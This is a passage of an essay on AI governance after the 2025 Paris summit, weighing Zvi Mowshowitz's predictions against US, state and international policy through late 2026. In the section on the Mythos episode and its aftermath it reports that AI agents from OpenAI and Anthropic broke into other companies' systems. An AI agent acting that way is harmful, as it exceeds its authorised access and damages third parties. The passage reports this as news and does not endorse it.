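- **xAI, Musk's company:** an honest draft that named the tests it would use and admitted its plans for loss of control were unfinished, but leaned too heavily on benchmarks.
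- **Meta:** full of disdain for the whole exercise.

None of the companies presented its framework at the summit itself, according to CSIS. Ó hÉigeartaigh recalls that the presentations took place in hotels around Paris.

Mowshowitz then used his four conditions to judge whether promises like these could work, and found that at most one held. It was more or less true that only a few companies mattered. Not all of them were willing, since Meta had made its attitude plain, though he wasn't sure Meta still counted as a frontier developer. Outsiders could not see enough of what the companies were doing, now that Biden's order was gone and SB 1047 had failed. He didn't separately discuss whether governments would intervene in time, but wrote that he had "less than no faith in this, at this point".

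He also disagreed with Wildeford about why companies break such promises. Wildeford called it a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating, no matter what the others do. Mowshowitz called it a stag hunt, in which hunters do best if they all go after the stag, but anyone who expects the others to give up should settle for a rabbit. Cooperation can then last as long as the players trust each other. He thought the reaction to DeepSeek had destroyed that trust, because people treated one Chinese company's success as proof that someone had already defected.

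### Other verdicts on Paris

Wildeford shared much of Mowshowitz's disappointment and was glad that Britain and the United States had not signed. But he expected the mood to change again. He argued that the consensus about AI had been different in each of the previous four years, and that people tend to overreact to the latest change, as they did during the COVID pandemic. He also thought Vance was right about much, including European overregulation and the need to protect American chips.

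Mark MacCarthy, who teaches at Georgetown University, welcomed the summit's turn away from AI safety, which horrified Mowshowitz. In *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* (2025), he calls extinction a far-fetched worry that distracts from real dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation. He wanted Britain and the United States to complete that turn by signing the summit statement. His argument gained some support within days, when Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on dangers of the kind he listed. But the statement was an odd one for him to recommend. It doesn't mention biological weapons or cyberattacks any more than it mentions extinction, so people who wanted governments to concentrate on those dangers also had reason to be disappointed.

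Dario Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity" in a statement published by Anthropic. He wanted the next one to focus on keeping democracies ahead, on security risks, including those from autonomous AI, and on economic disruption, and he asked governments to enforce the transparency of companies' safety plans. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the International AI Safety Report, also said the summit had missed its opportunity to take major risks seriously. Mowshowitz thought both men were being polite. In his view, governments were tearing down what already existed, which was worse than missing a chance to build something. Amodei, at least, seems to have been holding back, since he later said on the podcast *Hard Fork* that because of that conference "some people are going to look like fools" (quoted in Reece, 2025).

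Mowshowitz is inconsistent about how much hope remains for international cooperation. Early in the post he writes that the dream of the summits seems to be dead, and that he had tried to write otherwise but could no longer believe it. He later says that hopes for international coordination on existential risk are "utterly collapsing". But near the end he writes, "I do not think all future international cooperation dead, or anything like that".

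These statements are partly compatible, since a series of meetings can end while other cooperation continues. But he also agrees that effective international governance looks very dead for now, and adds that humanity therefore does too. He becomes more hopeful when he turns from describing the situation to telling readers not to give up. He has hope because policies can be reversed quickly and because he expects more capable AI, probably along with some disasters, to force people to face the problem.

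Ó hÉigeartaigh, the source of much of the pessimism, advised against trying to refocus the next summit, in India, on safety. He proposed that countries deal with the most dangerous risks in separate, narrower talks, which he thought the United States would find easier to accept. Chinese experts had come to Paris calling for cooperation on those risks.

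## Which of his predictions had held up by late 2026?

Mowshowitz gave no probabilities and almost no dates for his early 2025 predictions, so nobody can score them properly. Some were closer to warnings or hopes, but five are definite enough to compare with events. He thought the federal government would no longer know what companies were building, that states would have to act, and that Washington would probably act only after a crisis, without having prepared. He also thought that international coordination was collapsing but could recover quickly, and that Vance could change his mind.

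### What the government can see

Mowshowitz heard of a second threat after the reporting requirement had lapsed. In *AI #104*, later in February 2025, he wrote that the administration was about to fire every "probationary" employee at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which housed the American AI Safety Institute. Probationary employees are those recently hired or promoted. Most of the government's AI experts were new, so he expected the cuts to remove a large share of them.

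He was more alarmed by this than by almost anything else the administration did on AI. He disagreed with officials who refused to give up any AI progress for safety, but he could understand them. But the institute also helped companies test their models and helped the government use AI, so destroying it would achieve nothing. He called keeping it, even under new leadership, his red line, and pleaded with readers to do whatever they could to save it. Some replied that a loud campaign by people known for worrying about extinction might make the institute a target.

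The US AI Safety Institute survived the cuts at NIST, which dismissed about 70 probationary employees in early March 2025, far fewer than the nearly 500 that early reports had suggested. In June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety" as Britain had done with its own institute in February.

CAISI then became more useful than Mowshowitz had feared. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release, and said it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships. It had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Mowshowitz reprinted the announcement in *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* because officials had taken the original down during a dispute over who should run such tests.

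Mowshowitz was too pessimistic about the institute, but his doubts about how much it could find out were better founded. Companies can choose whether to take part, whereas Biden's proposed rule would have required them to. CAISI was also tiny. Mowshowitz described it as a $15 million pilot programme, and he largely blamed its size for the surprise when Anthropic revealed a model with exceptional hacking ability that spring.

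It's not clear how voluntary the testing is. Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in government contracting whom Mowshowitz quoted, doubted that a company with no interest in selling to the government would accept CAISI's terms. Mowshowitz disagreed. He thought companies were happy to accept tests that would hardly slow them down, because doing so earned them goodwill and helped them avoid a compulsory system. If he is right, the arrangement depends on the tests continuing to cause companies little work or delay.

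### The Action Plan

In July 2025, the administration published the AI Action Plan that EO 14179 had called for, and Mowshowitz was pleasantly surprised. He titled his review *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good* and said in its first line that he was serious. He thought the proposals were far better than the rhetoric around them and found it hard to imagine this administration approving a much better plan.

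Several of the plan's proposals addressed his worries from February. CAISI would lead evaluations of frontier models for national security risks, and agencies would recruit leading AI researchers. The plan also called for research into interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and control, stricter enforcement of chip export rules, and screening to stop people from ordering dangerous genetic material. Mowshowitz thought most of these were good ideas that lacked enough force. He asked how officials would ensure that they tested models before release, and what they would do if they found a risk.

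He had two main objections to the plan. One was that officials might use federal funding to punish states for almost any AI law. The other was its demand that the government buy only AI systems free from "ideological bias". He feared this could mean imposing the White House's own idea of neutrality, but the order that put it into practice reassured him. He also noticed that the plan never mentioned existential risk, loss of control or even AGI. He believed the people who wrote it were preparing for AGI as best they could without saying so.

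In January, Mowshowitz had hoped that the phrase "human flourishing" in EO 14179 was a sign of concern about extinction. The plan's introduction used the phrase again, in a promise that winning the AI race would bring "a new golden age of human flourishing". Mowshowitz remarked that this passage allowed for no downside. The phrase turned out to mean little, though the policy was better than he had feared.

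Some readers thought Mowshowitz had been too lenient with the administration by setting its rhetoric aside. He partly agreed, writing that he should have stressed how terrible he found both the rhetoric and the administration's overall course, but he didn't withdraw his praise for the proposals. Another reader urged him not to change anything, arguing that plenty of people already commented on Trump and few could explain what agencies were supposed to do under a plan.

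### State laws

The prediction about states has held up best. In September 2025 California Governor Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower successor to the bill he had vetoed a year earlier. It uses the same compute threshold as Biden's order. The largest developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and developers must report serious safety incidents to the state. New York followed in December with the RAISE Act, which imposes similar duties.

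These laws restored part of what the federal government had given up and made the Seoul promise to publish a safety framework a legal duty for the biggest companies. But states have no intelligence agencies and cannot run tests that depend on classified information, which Mowshowitz considered the irreplaceable part of the federal institute's work.

In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Trump kept asking for a single federal standard, and in December he issued an executive order on this, which the Federal Register printed as a continuation of EO 14179. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so the administration had to rely on lawsuits and financial pressure. According to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Taft, the order created a Justice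 Department task force to challenge state AI laws.

The department then joined a lawsuit by xAI against a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms, as Pillsbury reports. Mowshowitz had little reason to defend that law. In *AI #104* he had wished opponents of similar bills good luck, because he thought the bills would produce paperwork for useful products and do nothing about the real dangers. He did want the laws in California and New York. In June 2026 members of both parties circulated a discussion draft of a bill that would temporarily override some state AI laws. Six months later, in *AI #197* (2026), Mowshowitz covered a new essay by Dario Amodei on what federal AI legislation should contain.

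### From Mythos to the June 2026 order

His prediction about crises was tested in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected organisations, which used it to repair their own systems. Mondaq, a legal news service, attributes the administration's change in policy to Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber.

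The White House stopped Anthropic from giving more organisations access and considered reviewing new models before release, as the Food and Drug Administration reviews medicines. It then told the industry that the remarks about reviews had been taken out of context. Commerce Department officials and national security staff fought over who should evaluate models. David Sacks, who opposed building anything permanent, accused the security side of using the crisis to advance its agenda. Mowshowitz agreed that it was, and wrote that Sacks's allies should have strengthened the industry-friendly version at the Commerce Department while they had the chance.

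Trump planned to sign an order on 21 May but cancelled at the last minute. SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) says he told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it", and that several technology executives had reportedly objected. Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026) says he was concerned about American competitiveness. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before other trusted partners received it, and some in the industry wanted 14. The order he signed on 2 June allowed 30 days.

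The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a system with these parts:

- Agencies develop a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency uses it to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models".
- Developers may ask whether a model they are building qualifies, and may give the government access to it before they release it to other trusted partners.
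- Developers and officials together choose the partners who get early access, so that those partners can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

This partly answers Mowshowitz's question about testing models before release. It doesn't answer his other question, because the order doesn't authorise compulsory licensing or give officials any new power to delay a model that alarms them. The test covers only cyberattacks, a narrower range of dangers than Biden's order covered.

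In May, before the signing, Mowshowitz wrote that events were dragging the administration "kicking and screaming" into some awareness of catastrophic risk. He thought the first proposals were so badly made because people had spent three years treating all regulation as unthinkable and so hadn't thought about it. He also complained that officials treated the hacking threat as a one-off, when he expected other AI abilities to cause many more such shocks.

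The sequence fits his prediction fairly well, with two reservations. Mythos was more a warning than a disaster, since the company that built the model had announced the danger and restricted access itself. The government was also somewhat prepared, because the Action Plan had assigned frontier evaluations to CAISI ten months earlier. Lobbying weakened the order at least as much as poor preparation did. Officials had a stronger draft and chose not to use it. *AI #176 Part 2* quotes a departing White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, as saying that Trump would never support formal licensing.

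Within months, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. These break-ins were closer to the disasters Mowshowitz had in mind. Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Two weeks later, on 29 September, he signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the accord calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and that Trump described it as "morally binding".

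The companies also promised to work to keep their systems from hacking others in unintended ways, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety but named no members. In a poll taken shortly before the accord, 73% of Americans said they worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. Amodei called the accord "a start", while Sacks treated it as the solution.

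Mowshowitz was right that trouble would make officials act, but a worse crisis had so far led only to another voluntary agreement.

### Summits and declarations after Paris

For more than a year after the Paris summit, little happened to contradict Mowshowitz's pessimism about international coordination. India hosted the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026 and focused it on economic and social benefits. More than 80 countries, this time including the United States, endorsed its declaration, but the commitments were voluntary. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit that his government rejected global governance of AI.

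The mood changed later that year. The Straits Times reported that Singapore had proposed a UN convention on AI safety. On 9 November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The signatories included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to warn one another about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or shared limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

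Macron's government had therefore sponsored the statement that Mowshowitz called worse than nothing and, 21 months later, a declaration about the subject he had accused it of burying. China and dozens of other states had signed the earlier statement, but only six countries signed the new one, and the two that matter most for frontier AI were not among them. Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a global framework for AI risks, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

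Mowshowitz also thought policy could reverse quickly. In *AI #104* he endorsed Wildeford's point that the consensus on AI kept shifting, and wrote that it wouldn't surprise him if the mood were different within two months. This was his closest thing to a dated forecast, and it was about a year too early, since the Action Plan of July 2025 still presented AI as a race to win. A reader who replied to him was further off, expecting no such shift for four years. When the White House began discussing reviews of new models in May 2026, Mowshowitz took it as confirmation that positions can change fast under enough pressure. By November, governments had changed what they said about AI risk but had agreed to very little.

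### Vance

Vance's statements since Paris haven't moved steadily in one direction. In May 2025 he told Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* that technology more often makes workers productive than replaces them, according to City Journal, which welcomed his optimism. He had made the same argument in Paris. But when Douthat brought up pausing AI development, Vance said he didn't know whether America could, because China might not stop.

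Vance sounded more worried about AI in 2026. In May he told Air Force Academy graduates that humans, not machines, must make decisions over life and death. *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (Lotz, 2026) covers a podcast interview in which he objected to a burial ceremony for a retired AI model and called asking AI for marital advice "kind of satanic". The headline of CBN News' *AI Tells Future Self to Break Free from Humans* (2026) describes him as warning of a "Frankenstein". These remarks show unease about AI, but mostly about how people use and treat it, which differs from Mowshowitz's fear.

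Vance had moved less on regulation. In mid-September 2026, frontier companies were asking for government limits. Amodei had called for slower development, and Sam Altman had warned that people could lose control of the future to AI. Vance said the requests felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse", as Sunil (2026) reports in *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*. He had voiced the same suspicion in Paris, but by September he could point to much more recent requests.

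Vance explained his position most fully after the White House meeting on 29 September. In IANS's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance* (2026), he said that a machine takeover is "just not gonna happen" and named hacking as the most obvious danger from frontier models. He wanted to rely on competition and existing product liability law, and to add rules if those failed. He also said that regulations "can actually make us safer" if officials design them carefully. That is warmer in tone than his Paris speech, though it goes only a little beyond his brief aside there about safety. But he had become more dismissive of the risk that matters most to Mowshowitz, that people could lose control of AI.

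Vance's position changed most clearly on workers. In Paris he had expected AI to raise wages. On 1 December 2026 he warned that AI could create extreme inequality of wealth and turn Americans into "wage slaves" (translated back from the Russian), according to *Вэнс предупредил, что ИИ может превратить американцев в "наемных рабов"* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti.
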